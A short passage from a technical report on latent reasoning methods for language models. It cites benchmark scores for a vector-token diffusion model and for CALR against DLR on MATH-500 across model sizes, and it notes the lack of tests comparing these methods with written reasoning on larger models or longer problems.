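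Cheng's model uses a vector for every token instead of a small code. Its main network has 638 million parameters, and after reinforcement learning it scores 69.0% on GSM8K and 32.4% on MATH-500 with 64 denoising steps. With eight attempts, it reaches 80.8% and 53.8%. These are strong results for its size, although the vectors come from the activations of a 4-billion-parameter model. This design can still revise a whole solution at once, but it no longer separates a compact plan from its wording.

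Some latent methods improve with model size. *CALR* (2026) scored 34.6%, 43.3% and 55.7% on MATH-500 with Qwen3-VL models of 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Its lead over DLR grew from 5.2 to 15.9 points when neither used reinforcement learning, but DLR is also a latent method, so this doesn't show that the gap to written reasoning is closing.

As of December 2026, no published test appears to compare a learned prior over thoughts with written reasoning on a model larger than 8 billion parameters, or on problems whose written solutions run to thousands of tokens. A compact thought could save the most time on those long problems, but they also require the longest chains of dependent steps, which a fixed number of denoising steps may not be able to replace.
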